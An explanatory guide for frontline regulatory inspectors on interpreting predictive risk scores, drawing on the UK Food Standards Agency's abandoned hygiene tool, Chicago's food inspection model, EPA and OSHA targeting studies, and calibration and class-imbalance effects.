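# What frontline inspectors need to know about a predictive risk score before acting on it

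## How a risk score reaches an inspector

A predictive risk score is a number that a model or a set of rules gives to a premises, a firm or a shipment to help a regulator decide whether to inspect it and how soon. Regulators use such scores for restaurants, workplaces, waste sites and imported goods. The person who acts on the score is usually a frontline officer, such as an environmental health officer in a town council or a labour inspector. That officer rarely helped build the model and often knows things about the business that were not included in it.

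Inspectorates rank premises because they have more to inspect than they can visit. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, councils enforce food hygiene law and the Food Standards Agency, the national regulator, monitors how they do it. *Local authority performance update* (Barnhouse, 2026), a paper for the agency's board, reports that 36,057 registered food businesses had no hygiene rating yet in April 2026. That is less than half the peak of 77,036 in April 2021, after the pandemic had kept officers out of kitchens for a year, but still about 5,000 more than before the pandemic. Councils received around 104,000 new registrations in 2025/26 and had the equivalent of 1,582 full-time hygiene officers in post, so each officer had about 66 new businesses to cover in addition to those already registered.

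Councils already prioritise most of their work without machine learning. After an inspection, a business goes into a risk category from A (highest) to E (lowest), which determines how soon the next visit is due. When councils run short of time, they postpone low-risk visits first. According to Barnhouse, in April 2026 they were behind on 1.8% of the checks due at category A premises and 50.1% of those due at category E.

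Under this system, though, a business has no category until someone inspects it. Most new businesses are probably fine, since 97% of rated establishments hold a rating of 3 or better on a scale from 0 to 5, though new ones may well do somewhat worse. But a council that inspects new registrations in order of arrival will reach the bad kitchens early only by luck.

### From an inspection record to a list

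A risk score is built from records of past inspections. The Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* leaflet on component scores lists three things a food hygiene officer checks: how hygienically staff handle food, the condition of the premises, and how the business manages and records food safety. The officer gives each area a number, and the three numbers together determine the rating customers see on the door.

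A model's builders start with a table of a few hundred thousand of these visits, with one row per business. One column holds the outcome of the inspection, called the label. The other columns hold the factors, which are the model's inputs, such as business type, opening hours and the area's average rating. The model is a rule that predicts the label from the factors. Its builders fit it to the old rows, where they know the outcome, and then use it to predict the outcome for new rows. The output for each new row is the score, which the officer sees on a web page or in a spreadsheet.

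People make choices at each of these steps. They pick the outcome to predict, decide which factors to include and how many years of records to use, and design the page, which is the only part the inspector sees.

### Weights from experts and weights from data

Not every risk score comes from a model of this kind. In the older and still more common approach, experts sit down and decide how many points each thing is worth. Cornwall Council's *Guide to food inspection scores* gives a business 25 points for almost total non-compliance with the law, 20 for a general failure to comply, 15 for some major non-compliance and 10 for lesser faults, with extra points where more than 20 vulnerable people, such as hospital patients or small children, are at risk. Officers add up the points, and the total decides the category. (Here a high number is bad, whereas on the public rating a high number is good.)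 Written out, the rule is just

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x records a fact about the business and each w is a weight that a committee chose.

Rules like this can affect who may inspect a business. The *Food Law Practice Guidance England* allows a competent officer without a full qualification to carry out routine hygiene checks at certain lower-risk premises, but only if the business has 10 points or fewer for the type of food and how it handles it, and 0 for its method of processing. An officer can look up the points to see why a business does or does not meet these limits.

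A learned model takes its weights from the data instead. LightGBM, the software framework behind the food hygiene tool described below, builds its rule out of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions (is it a takeaway? does it open late?) with a number at the end of each branch. The software fits one tree to the past inspections, measures where the predictions miss the recorded outcomes, fits a second tree to correct those misses, and repeats this many times. For a yes/no outcome such as "compliant", the usual set-up adds the trees together and converts the sum into a probability:

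F = F₀ + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−F))

F₀ is a starting value, the same for every business, and each h is the number that one tree gives to this business. Suppose, with invented figures, that F₀ is 2.0, which corresponds to an 88% probability of compliance. The first tree subtracts 0.6 for takeaways, and the second subtracts 0.3 for takeaways that open late. A late-opening takeaway then has F = 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% probability of compliance. An officer could follow two trees on paper, but not hundreds. There may also be no single weight for late opening to look up, because its effect can differ between a takeaway and a hotel.

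Expert weights can stay wrong for years because nothing in the procedure tests them against outcomes, but an officer who disagrees with one can identify it. Learned weights have passed some test against past outcomes, but unless someone supplies the reasons for a score separately, an officer who disagrees with it can't tell which part to dispute.

Labour inspectorates use both rules and models. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration selects some workplaces by a published rule about the injury rates that employers report, while the Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority has used a model, fitted to its own past inspections, that sorts workplaces into risk groups. The inputs vary too. Dubai Municipality is rolling out a system that scans customer reviews for mentions of food poisoning or pests and assigns risk scores to what it finds, according to Khaleej Times' *Dubai restaurants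 to face AI food safety checks with cameras* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration has AI tools that predict which seafood shipments break the law, according to National Law Review's *FDA Continues Shift of Inspections to States and Development of AI Tools* (2026).

### The Food Standards Agency's hygiene tool

The British food hygiene tool is a good case to follow in detail because the Food Standards Agency published an unusually full description of it. The agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* (2022) is a transparency record, a standard public form on which UK government bodies set out what an algorithm does and who uses it. It covers a web application with the narrow purpose of helping councils decide which businesses awaiting an initial inspection to visit first. Jesse Williams, the head of the rating scheme, explained the motive in Government Transformation's *How AI can help local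 authorities prioritise food inspections*: the pandemic had diverted food teams to other work just as new business registrations were rising.

Cognizant, an IT contractor, built the tool with the agency and a group of councils. The model drew on about 120 data descriptors from three sources: the agency's own rating data, the 2011 census, and an open database of businesses and places from the mapping company HERE. The agency grouped the descriptors under seven headings:

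- business category and type
- business name and address
- the local authority and its average hygiene rating
- demographics of the area
- business size
- socio-economic and census details of the area
- operating hours

A blogger published more detail, obtained through freedom of information requests, in *Algorithm to suggest food inspections abandoned* (2024). The census items included residents' country of birth, passports held and language, along with house prices and life expectancy. The model also appears to have received HERE data on whether an outlet was Chinese, Asian, Middle Eastern or Indian.

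In the same record, the Food Standards Agency listed what councils usually considered when triaging new businesses by hand. They looked at the type of food and how the business handles it, the operator's history, the structure of the premises, whether the business caters to priority groups, and how far its food travels. None of the seven published headings covers the operator's history or the structure of the premises, so the model was working largely from the kind of business and the kind of place it was in. That isn't necessarily a flaw, because a business that has never been inspected has no violations to learn from, and a model has to use whatever data exists for every business in the country.

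Officers could get the predictions as a table, as an interactive map or as a downloadable spreadsheet file, and only for businesses in their own council's area. Across these formats the agency listed the following information:

- the code and name of the local authority
- the name, type and postcode of the business
- a prediction of whether the business was compliant, with a predicted rating from 0 to 5
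- the probability that the business was compliant

That is the complete list, and it includes no reasons for the predictions. An officer could learn that a new café had a predicted rating of 2, but not whether that came from its opening hours, size or neighbourhood. The officer could not check, because councils handled only the predictions and had no access to the underlying data. The probability may also have been easy to miss. The agency's summary of the table and the map mentions only the predicted compliance and the predicted rating, and according to the blogger, the probability appeared in a more detailed version of the output.

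The Food Standards Agency's later case study, *Developing an AI-based Proof of Concept that prioritises businesses*, reports that the developers assessed the importance of the factors in every version of the model. They also examined predictions "at a local and global level", which in this field normally means for single cases as well as for the model overall. An explanation of why a given café scored badly therefore probably existed or would have been easy to produce, which makes its absence from what the agency listed for the officer more striking.

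Councils could choose whether to use the tool. The agency told those that did to combine the predictions with officers' knowledge of local businesses when deciding which to visit first and when updating the inspection plan. They were not to substitute a predicted rating for a real one or set priorities from the prediction alone. The main risks the agency identified included officers relying on the tool too much or too little, and a predicted rating influencing the inspection itself.

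To get this across, the agency relied on a user guide and neither provided nor required training. The guide explained how to access the service, what its features were, and, in its frequently asked questions, how the agency recommended using it. This seems thin for a tool whose safe use depended on officers weighing a probability against their own knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Food Safety and Authenticity*, a report from the FSA Science Council, the agency's independent advisers, describes a workshop exercise on AI at ports of entry. Officials there stressed that some users might avoid a complex tool altogether if they lacked training or trust. This is opinion rather than measurement, and it concerned a different kind of tool, but the problem would be the same for a busy hygiene team.

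### What became of the tool

The tool never went into live use. Its pilot began in April 2022 and, according to the blogger, lasted six weeks, involved fifteen councils and cost £100,000. During testing, the Food Standards Agency handed the next phase to two other firms, Kainos and Faculty. In June 2023 the agency described the tool as a proof of concept and cited "multiple reasons and competing priorities" for not taking it further.

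The freedom of information account, *Algorithm to suggest food inspections abandoned*, is more specific than the official one. It says the agency had ethical concerns that the data on demographics and type of food could produce biases against certain kinds of business, and that many councils had found their own ways through the backlog. The official explanation is compatible with this but too vague to show how much the concern about bias mattered. Barnhouse's figures fit the explanation about the backlog quite well. The number of unrated businesses had already fallen from 77,036 to 51,113 by April 2022, when the pilot started, and it fell to 39,454 over the following year. Neither account gives a figure for how often the predictions were right, so the decision to drop the tool is not evidence that it predicted badly.

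Somebody who found the tool on the government's website could easily miss all this. The government republished the Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* record on 29 February 2024, still with the 2022 text, including a pilot "planned for beginning in April 2022". The record has no note that the agency had decided against the tool eight months before that.

Officers are again triaging new businesses using written rules. In October 2025 the Food Standards Agency revised its codes of practice to let councils prioritise businesses when they first register (*FSA publishes updated food law codes of practice and practice guidance*). An officer now does a desktop assessment of each one, and the result determines whether the first visit has to happen within 28 days.

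### What the officer could not tell from the screen

An officer in one of the pilot councils might open the table and find a new café with a predicted rating of 2, a prediction of "not compliant" and a 41% probability of compliance. The table does have these fields, though the figures here are invented. It leaves out several things that matter for the officer's decision.

- What does "compliant" mean here? The blogger's documents show that it meant a rating of 3, 4 or 5, but the word alone could just as well mean that the business is breaking no rules at all.
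- If the council inspected a hundred businesses with a score of 41%, would about 41 of them turn out compliant? And is 41% unusually low for a new business in this area, or typical?
- Which factors pulled this café down? If the cause is a wrong business type in the database, the officer can discount the score in a minute. If it is the census profile of the street, then the officer is looking at figures that were eleven years old when the pilot ran.
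- Does the model work as well for unusual businesses, such as a bakery in somebody's home, as it does for high-street takeaways?
- The officer remembers that the café's owner ran a dirty kitchen across town. Is that already in the score, or should it move the café further up the list?
- How far can the officer depart from the predicted order, and does anyone need a written reason?

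## The event a score predicts

The word "compliant" in the hygiene tool's table did not tell an officer exactly what the model was predicting. The name for this is the target event, the precisely defined outcome whose probability a model estimates. An officer needs to know five things about it:

- the unit, which may be a business, a site or a single shipment
- the outcome, or what has to happen
- the severity threshold, or how bad it has to be before it counts
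- the time window in which it has to happen
- the condition, or what the prediction assumes the regulator will do (usually, that an officer inspects)

They fit into one sentence, which a regulator could print above the list of scores:

> This is the estimated probability that [unit] will have [outcome], of at least [severity], within [time window], if [condition].

For three kinds of inspection, using models described in this section and the last, the sentence comes out like this:

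- **Food hygiene:** the estimated probability that this newly registered business will get a hygiene rating of 2 or lower at its first inspection, if the council inspects it.
- **Hazardous waste:** the estimated probability that this facility will turn out to have a violation, of any severity, at its next inspection, if the environmental regulator inspects it.
- **Workplace safety:** the expected number of injuries a year at this workplace, counting only those that keep someone off work, over this year and the next four, if the labour inspectorate does not select it for inspection.

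The condition is the easiest part to leave out. A model learns from labels, and a site has a label only if somebody inspected it and recorded what they saw. (Sites that nobody has inspected have no labels, which is a separate problem.) The food and waste scores therefore estimate how likely an inspector is to find something on a visit, and what an inspector finds may differ from what is there. An officer could easily call all three predictions "the risk", but the workplace prediction has the opposite condition and is a number of injuries rather than a probability. It predicts how many people are likely to get hurt at a site if the inspectorate picks somewhere else.

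Some scores also run the other way. The British hygiene tool gave the probability that a business was compliant, so low numbers were bad, and an officer who sorted the spreadsheet from highest to lowest would have put the best kitchens at the top. The conversion is easy when there are only two outcomes:

P(not compliant) = 1 − P(compliant)

A 41% probability of compliance is a 59% probability of a rating of 2 or lower. But people can misjudge differences between scores even when they know that a higher score means compliance is more likely. A fall in the probability of compliance from 95% to 90% doubles the probability of failure, from 5% to 10%, but it looks trivial. It seems better to print the probability of failure on a list meant to find failures.

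### Any violation or a serious one

The severity threshold can change the order of the whole list. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspects about 1,500 facilities a year under the federal law on hazardous waste. Data Science for Social Good, a fellowship programme known as DSSG, built a model to help it choose them. About 30% of past inspections had found a violation, and about 26% of those violations had led to formal enforcement, which the team considered as a rough sign of seriousness. That gave it two candidate events with very different base rates:

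P(any violation) = 0.30

P(formal enforcement) = 0.30 × 0.26 ≈ 0.08

A model can put sites in a different order depending on which of these it predicts. Here are two sites with invented figures:

| | Chance of any violation | Share of violations that lead to enforcement | Chance of formal enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small workshop | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Chemical plant | 25% | 40% | 10% |

An inspector would visit the workshop first using a model that predicts any violation, but the plant first using one that predicts formal enforcement, even if both models were perfectly accurate.

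The team chose any violation as the label because formal enforcement comes about a year and a half after the inspection on average, and in the slowest case it took 27 years. If the team had used enforcement, the data would have counted many recent offenders as clean because their cases were still open. An inspector decides on the day of the inspection whether there was a violation. I think this is the usual trade-off in choosing a label. The event that the regulator cares about most is slow to appear in the records and patchily recorded, so the builders use a quicker one.

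 The cost is that a leaking drum and a badly labelled one may count the same.

Predicting any violation, regardless of seriousness, also makes DSSG's projected benefit less reliable. The team multiplied the extra violations it expected to find by the 26% enforcement rate, and then by 3,000 tons of pollution avoided per enforcement case, for a projected rise in the annual reduction from 340,000 tons to 960,000. This assumes that the violations at the top of the model's list are as serious as the average violation, but a model fitted to any violation gives no particular reason to expect that. If the top of the list is full of careless record-keepers, the real gain would be much smaller.

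DSSG's *Predictive Enforcement of Pollution and Hazardous Waste Violations* describes how an earlier team, the 2015 fellows, weighted its scores for severity, using the potential size of the violation, its effect on health and the environment, and the likely outcome of enforcement. The weighted score is closer to what the EPA wanted, but it is no longer a probability, so an officer can't read 0.4 as a four-in-ten chance.

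Small differences in the definition also change what counts as a high score. *Predicting Environmental Waste Violations for Large Quantity Generators in New York* (Gervet, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) modelled the same kind of outcome under the same law. It counted a large waste producer in New York as positive if any inspection in a given calendar year found a violation. The base rate was 48%, against 30% in the DSSG project. Some of the gap may reflect New York or the size of the sites rather than the definition. Either way, a score of 40% is well above average in the DSSG project but below average in the New York study.

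### A likely event can be a minor one

People easily move from "this site has a high score" to "this site is more dangerous" and on to "we should inspect it first". The reasoning fails if the likely event is a minor one. A simple way to compare sites is to multiply the probability of the event by the harm it would do:

expected harm = probability × harm if it happens

A site with a 30% chance of a harm rated 1 has an expected harm of 0.3. A site with a 10% chance of a harm rated 5 has an expected harm of 0.5, so it should come first on this measure although its score is a third as high. The score gives only the probability, so the reader has to judge whether the harm is a 5 or a 2, which is the same sort of judgement as the points in Cornwall's scheme.

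Chicago's food inspection model is an example of how much a single label can cover. The city's health department began using it in 2015 to decide the order of routine inspections at more than 15,000 food establishments. The department's head of food protection draws up the schedule using the scores and other knowledge. The inspectors do not see the scores. Because the city published the data and code, Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic were able to carry out the first independent analysis, *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019).

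The model predicted whether an inspector would cite the establishment for at least one of 14 critical violations, the most serious of three levels, at a routine inspection. This happened in 14.1% of the training data. The model treated all 14 violations alike, but some are much more common than others. In the city's records from 2010 to mid-2018, two violations involving food temperature and storage made up more than half of the nearly 12,000 critical citations. Only 90 were for rodents, insects and other animals, and 8 were for staff working with infections. So a high score in Chicago mostly meant a likely problem with keeping food hot or cold. That can make people ill, but an inspector who takes "critical violation" to mean rats will usually be wrong.

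The event can also change when the rules do. In July 2018, Chicago adopted a new food code that organized violations differently, and after that the model predicted a category that inspectors no longer used. Kannan and colleagues suggested matching old violation codes to new ones so the city could keep using its past records.

It is also unclear how closely violations track illness. Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, cite a study from the Seattle area in which restaurants with worse inspection scores were likely to have more outbreaks, and one from Miami-Dade County that found no correlation. (The Seattle scores were out of 100, with low numbers bad.)

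### How strictness gets into the label

A label records what an inspector wrote down, and inspectors differ in how often they cite violations. Chicago sorted its food inspectors into six groups, named after train lines to protect the inspectors' identities. In the training data, the Purple group cited a critical violation in 40.6% of its inspections, while the Brown group cited one in 2.4%.

There is strong evidence that most of this difference comes from the inspectors, rather than from Purple inspectors having worse restaurants. Singh and colleagues looked at restaurants that inspectors from more than one group had visited, which was most of them, and the rates hardly changed, at 40.2% for Purple and 2.5% for Brown. This pooled comparison is imperfect because the two groups worked largely in different parts of the city. But when inspectors from two different groups made successive visits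 to the same restaurant, the group with the higher overall rate was again more likely to report a violation.

The Chicago model used the inspector's group as a factor, and it had more influence than anything else. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weights and converts the total into a probability, so the difference between two weights shows how much the odds change. The weight was 1.555 for Purple and −1.306 for Brown:

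e^(1.555 − (−1.306)) = e^2.861 ≈ 17.5

If the model gives a restaurant a 3% chance of a critical violation with an inspector from the Brown group, it gives the same restaurant about a 35% chance with one from the Purple group, all else being equal. By comparison, a critical violation at the last visit multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. The two papers disagree about which inspector's group the model uses. Kannan and colleagues describe it as that of the previous inspector, and Singh and colleagues as that of the inspector making the visit.

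In a two-month test, the model put all 99 establishments last seen by Purple inspectors among the first 234 of 1,637 visits. Inspectors found critical violations at 43 of the 99, so the ranking predicted citations quite well. It is a much less convincing guide to danger. Singh and colleagues point out that some restaurants that passed with a Brown inspector probably deserve more scrutiny than many that failed with a Purple one. A low citation rate also does not show that an inspector is missing problems, because some inspectors prefer to explain the fault and help the owner fix it on the spot.

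This casts doubt on the model's main result, which was that inspectors following the new order in the city's simulation found critical violations about seven days earlier on average. Part of that gain came from moving strict inspectors' visits to the front of the schedule. The strictest inspectors worked mainly in the north and centre of the city, so in two of Chicago's nine areas, inspectors following the model's schedule would have found violations at least ten days later than the city average.

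Leaving the inspector out of the model reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because other factors were correlated with who inspected where. Sorting within each group's list worked better but lost some of the speed. An officer can do much the same by using the scores to order their own visits, without comparing those scores with a colleague's.

Chicago is not unusual in this. Kannan and colleagues cite a study of Tennessee restaurants that found large differences among 190 inspectors, each with at least 100 inspections. In the Seattle area, inspectors were consistent about temperature violations but not about overall scores, which suggests that labels based on a measurement may be safer. (Even so, Chicago's Purple inspectors had the highest citation rates for temperature too.)

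The same inspector's strictness can also vary over a day. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports a study by Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel in which inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection of the day, and 1.5% more for each additional violation at the previous site. These effects are much smaller than the gap between Purple and Brown. They also matter less for a model because they should partly average out over thousands of visits, while consistent differences in strictness between inspectors do not if the same inspectors keep covering the same streets.

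### Whether an inspection would reduce the risk

Even if the event is serious and the label is sound, the site with the highest score shouldn't necessarily be inspected first, because an inspection may not change much there. David Michaels, then head of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), raised a version of this problem in Safety+Health's *Which worksites should OSHA inspect*. He asked whether inspectors should go where a worker had already been badly hurt, or where nobody had been hurt yet.

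Injuries and violations are different events. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that choosing workplaces by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully with the law, and misses firms that under-report injuries or whose hazards have not yet caused serious harm. A firm's record with other regulators may help identify those missed firms. The same article, also published in The Regulatory Review (2013), reports that OSHA penalties were higher at firms that had broken environmental rules more often.

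What matters for preventing harm is the difference that a visit makes. Write Y(0) for the injuries a workplace would have without an inspection and Y(1) for the injuries it would have with one:

benefit of inspecting = Y(0) − Y(1)

In a hypothetical example, an inspection might reduce injuries at a warehouse from 10 to 9.8, because most come from heavy lifting that no rule forbids. It might reduce injuries at a sawmill from 6 to 5, because the inspector makes the sawmill guard its blades. The sawmill is the better place to send an inspector, even though the warehouse has the higher risk.

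Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, tested how much this matters using an OSHA programme called Site-Specific Targeting, which listed workplaces that had high injury rates two years earlier. The main list held about 3,500 workplaces a year, and a reserve list held about 7,000 more. When a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software picked among them at random, so the workplaces OSHA selected could be compared fairly with similar ones it did not. The sample had 16,141 entries from the lists for 2001 to 2010, of which OSHA had assigned 6,977 to inspection.

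On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. A serious injury here means one that keeps somebody off work.

The researchers then built two models. One predicted how many serious injuries a workplace would have if OSHA did not select it, and the other estimated how much selection would reduce them. They fitted the models to a random half of the sample and tested them on the other half, repeating this 250 times. Finally, they worked out how many injuries OSHA would have prevented by spending the same number of inspections differently. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results:

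| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Highest past injuries | 1.9 times |
| Highest predicted injuries | 2.1 times |
| Largest estimated effect of inspection | 2.2 times |

The distinction between risk and preventable harm made little practical difference in this case, because choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries did almost as well as choosing those where an inspection would help most. In a further check of the 2007 to 2010 lists, Johnson and colleagues found slightly larger reductions at the workplaces chosen by predicted injuries, though the difference was well within the margin of error. One likely reason is that effects are harder to predict than injuries. Researchers can compare predicted injuries with what later happened at an uninspected workplace, but they can't check a predicted effect this way because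 they never observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection.

Most of the gain came from a simple rule based on past injuries, without machine learning. Conversable Economist attributes this to noise in a single year's injury rate, since one freak accident can put a firm on the list even if there is nothing for an inspector to fix. A four-year average is steadier. The unit of measurement probably matters too. OSHA's lists used injuries per 100 workers, while the model predicted the number of injuries, which favours large workplaces, where there are more injuries to prevent.

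These figures are less certain than they look. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that the researchers' pre-specified analysis found a 4% reduction in injuries at inspected workplaces over four years, with a p-value of 0.07. The funder called this "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". The 4% is conservative because OSHA later inspected about a quarter of the comparison group, and the published estimate of 9% is meant to adjust for that. The estimated gain from better targeting has also changed. In a 2017 version that used a different method, Johnson and colleagues estimated that better targeting would prevent 66% more injuries, rather than about twice as many.

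How long the benefit lasts is also uncertain. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) compares workplaces just above and just below the cutoff for the same OSHA programme's list. It reports fewer injuries in the year after the inspection cycle and no effect in later years.

Outside inspection, choosing people by risk can work badly. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) describes a field experiment in which a college reminded students to apply for financial aid. Targeting the students least likely to apply did very poorly. Reminders had less effect on students who were no longer enrolled, and someone who has left college would plausibly be both unlikely to apply and hard to persuade.

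A food or waste inspectorate can't assume that its case resembles OSHA's. The owner of the worst kitchen on the list may clean up after one visit, or may have already ignored five. OSHA could measure how much difference its inspections made because it had chosen some of them by lottery. A regulator that always works down its list from the top has no comparison group for measuring this.

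## What the probability means

The officer in the hygiene pilot example saw three things about one café: a 41% probability of compliance, a predicted rating of 2 and the label "not compliant". They support different conclusions, even though they come from the same tool. Other regulators show a band, such as high, medium or low, or a percentile, which is a score's place in the ranking of all scores. (The US Food and Drug Administration uses percentiles for imports.)

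| What the officer sees | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Probability: "22% chance of failing" | About 22 in 100 premises with this score will fail, if the model is calibrated | That this one will pass, or that it will fail |
| Percentile: "90th" | It scored higher than 90% of the premises on the list | Any particular chance of failing |
| Band: "high" | It scored above a line that somebody drew | Any particular chance of failing, or any ranking within the band |
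| Flag: "inspect" or "not compliant" | It scored on the wrong side of a single line | That it will probably fail |

Percentiles are easy to mistake for probabilities because both run from 0 to 100. If 66 restaurants on a list of 1,000 would fail an inspection, a perfect model would rank those 66 first, and the other 34 in the top 100 would pass. The average chance of failing in the top tenth therefore can't be more than 66%, and with a realistic model it would be far lower. A percentile also depends on what else is on the list. If the takeaways have the highest scores and the regulator moves them to a separate list, every hotel rises in the ranking even though nothing about the hotels has changed.

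Bands also hide how far apart two scores are. If the "high" band starts at 20%, premises at 21% get the same label as premises at 90%, but a different label from premises at 19%.

### Checking predicted rates against observed ones

A model is calibrated when the event occurs at about 30% of the premises it scores at 30%, and likewise for other scores. To check this, the builders take past inspections that they did not use to fit the model, group them by score, and compare the predicted rate in each group with the rate inspectors found.

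A study of food outlets in England and Wales contains enough information to do this, although its researchers did not present it that way. In *Predicting Food Safety Compliance for Informed Food Outlet Inspections*, Oldroyd, Morris and Birkin (2021) used the hygiene ratings of 308,655 outlets. Their model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicted whether an outlet was non-compliant from the type of business, the region and census data about the surrounding streets. They fitted it to 70% of the outlets and tested it on the remaining 92,595.

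Non-compliant here means a rating of 2 or lower, the same line as in the Food Standards Agency's tool. (The study first appeared as a preprint in March 2021. In its abstract, Oldroyd and colleagues defined non-compliance as a rating of 2 or higher, which would include the cleanest kitchens in the country. The inequality sign is the wrong way round, and the method section has it right.)

The researchers published how many outlets the model sorted correctly at two different cut-offs, 48.1% and 60.3%. Subtracting one set of counts from the other gives three groups:

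| Model's probability of non-compliance | Outlets | Non-compliant | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 48.1% | 65,780 | 957 | 1.5% |
| 48.1% to 60.3% | 9,927 | 515 | 5.2% |
| Above 60.3% | 16,888 | 4,624 | 27.4% |
| All outlets | 92,595 | 6,096 | 6.6% |

The model is good at ranking, since the observed rate of non-compliance climbs steeply from one group to the next, but its probabilities are badly wrong. If the model were calibrated, about half of the middle group would have been non-compliant, but only about one in twenty was.

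Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, uses a standard measure that reduces a table like this to one number:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of premises in the group) × |observed rate − average predicted probability|

For the food outlets, this comes to more than 10 percentage points, even if every score in the upper two groups was the lowest its group allows. The ordinary models in Liu's tests averaged about 5 percentage points across five public datasets.

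A regulator could easily miss the problem because the most common measure of a model's quality, the AUC, does not detect it. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen non-compliant outlet has a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guesswork, and Oldroyd and colleagues' model achieved 0.87. But the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would halve every predicted probability without changing the AUC.

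An inaccurate probability does not matter to an officer who only works down the list from the top, because the order is right. It matters when the officer uses the number itself, for example to multiply it by the harm a failure would do, to compare lists from two models, or to decide whether a visit is worth making. An officer who believes a 55% score will expect to find a problem on about every second visit, and after ten clean kitchens may conclude that the model is useless, even though it ranks kitchens quite well.

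Officers can't check whether the score is calibrated from their own caseload. If it is, about 6 of 20 premises scored at 30% should fail, but anything from 2 to 10 failures would be unremarkable. One clean kitchen with a high score is even weaker evidence. The regulator has to pool the results of many officers' visits and publish a table of predicted and actual failure rates.

### How many flags are false alarms

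The abstract of the food outlet study gives three figures for the final model:

- sensitivity of 0.843, the share of non-compliant outlets that the model flags
- specificity of 0.745, the share of compliant outlets that it leaves alone
- precision of 0.274, the share of flagged outlets that are non-compliant

Precision is the figure an officer needs, because it is the share of flagged outlets that inspectors would find non-compliant if they visited them all. The abstract gives the wrong precision. The study's results show that the abstract's sensitivity and specificity are for a cut-off of 48.1%, but its precision is for a cut-off of 60.3%. The precision at 48.1% is 0.192. The abstract's three figures could all be true of one cut-off only if about 10% of the outlets were non-compliant, but in the data 6.6% were.

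The correct figures for every 1,000 outlets are:

| | Cut-off 48.1% | Cut-off 60.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant outlets | 66 | 66 |
| Flagged | 290 | 182 |
| Flagged and non-compliant | 56 | 50 |
| False alarms | 234 | 132 |
| Non-compliant but not flagged | 10 | 16 |

An officer who hears that the model "identifies 84% of non-compliant outlets" could easily think that 84% of the flags are right. At the lower cut-off, only 19% are. The two percentages differ because compliant outlets outnumber non-compliant ones by about 14 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces a lot of false alarms. The general formula is:

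hit rate = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

With these figures it gives (0.843 × 0.066) / (0.843 × 0.066 + 0.255 × 0.934) ≈ 0.19.

Flags of this quality are still useful, because officers who visited flagged outlets would find problems about three times as often as if they chose outlets at random. Each hygiene officer had to cover 66 or so new businesses in 2025/26. If those businesses resembled the outlets in the study, the model would flag about 19 of them, correctly in 3 or 4 cases, and would usually miss at most one non-compliant business. The officer can therefore expect most of the 19 flagged businesses to be compliant.

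The hit rate also falls when the base rate falls, even if the model works as before. About 3% of rated businesses now have a rating of 2 or lower. That figure isn't directly comparable with the study's 6.6%, because Oldroyd and colleagues left out places such as schools, hospitals and care homes. But if the base rate among the outlets on a council's list were 3%, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only 9% of the flags would be right.

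### Why balanced training data inflates the score

The food outlet model's probabilities were too high because of how the researchers prepared the data. If only 7% of premises fail, a model can be right 93% of the time by predicting that all of them will pass. To avoid this, model builders often balance the training data so that failures and passes appear in equal numbers. They may discard passes at random (undersampling), duplicate failures at random (oversampling), or use SMOTE, which creates artificial failures by combining the features of real ones. Oldroyd and colleagues used a version of SMOTE that also discards some passes.

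A model fitted to balanced data learns that half of all premises fail. Suppose the builders keep every failure and discard passes at random until there are equal numbers of each. If there were originally 14.2 passes for every failure, each remaining pass stands for 14.2 real ones. The model gives a score of 80% to a type of outlet with 80 failures and 20 passes in the balanced data. But those 20 passes represent about 284 in the real population, so the true failure rate is 80 out of 364, or 22%.

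The same correction is easier to apply in odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

true odds = model odds × base-rate odds

A score of 80% has odds of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. A base rate of 6.6% has odds of 0.066 / 0.934 ≈ 0.07. Multiplying them gives 0.28, which converts back to 0.28 / 1.28 ≈ 22%. The result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate | True probability when a balanced model gives 80% |
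|---|---|
| 3% | 11% |
| 6.6% | 22% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 30% | 63% |

If the builders didn't use an equal mix of passes and failures, the officer or analyst also has to divide by the odds of failure in the training data. In the food outlet study, Oldroyd and colleagues fitted versions of their model to data with different proportions of failures and worked out the best cut-off for each, before adding any extra penalty for missed failures. The best cut-off was 6.7% with the original data, 47% with one failure for every two passes, 60% with equal numbers, and 73% with two failures for every pass. An officer would need to know which mix the builders had used to tell whether a score of 50% from one of these models was high.

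In theory, the correction is exact for random undersampling and oversampling, because these change the proportion of failures in the data but not what a failure looks like, though a fitted model will still have its own errors. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) provides a good test. Its models predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant, using data on 3,369 women, about a fifth of whom had malignant tumours. Models fitted to the original data gave accurate probabilities, but those fitted to balanced data overestimated the odds of cancer by a factor of 3.7 to 4.5, depending on the method, close to the 4.2 that the formula predicts.

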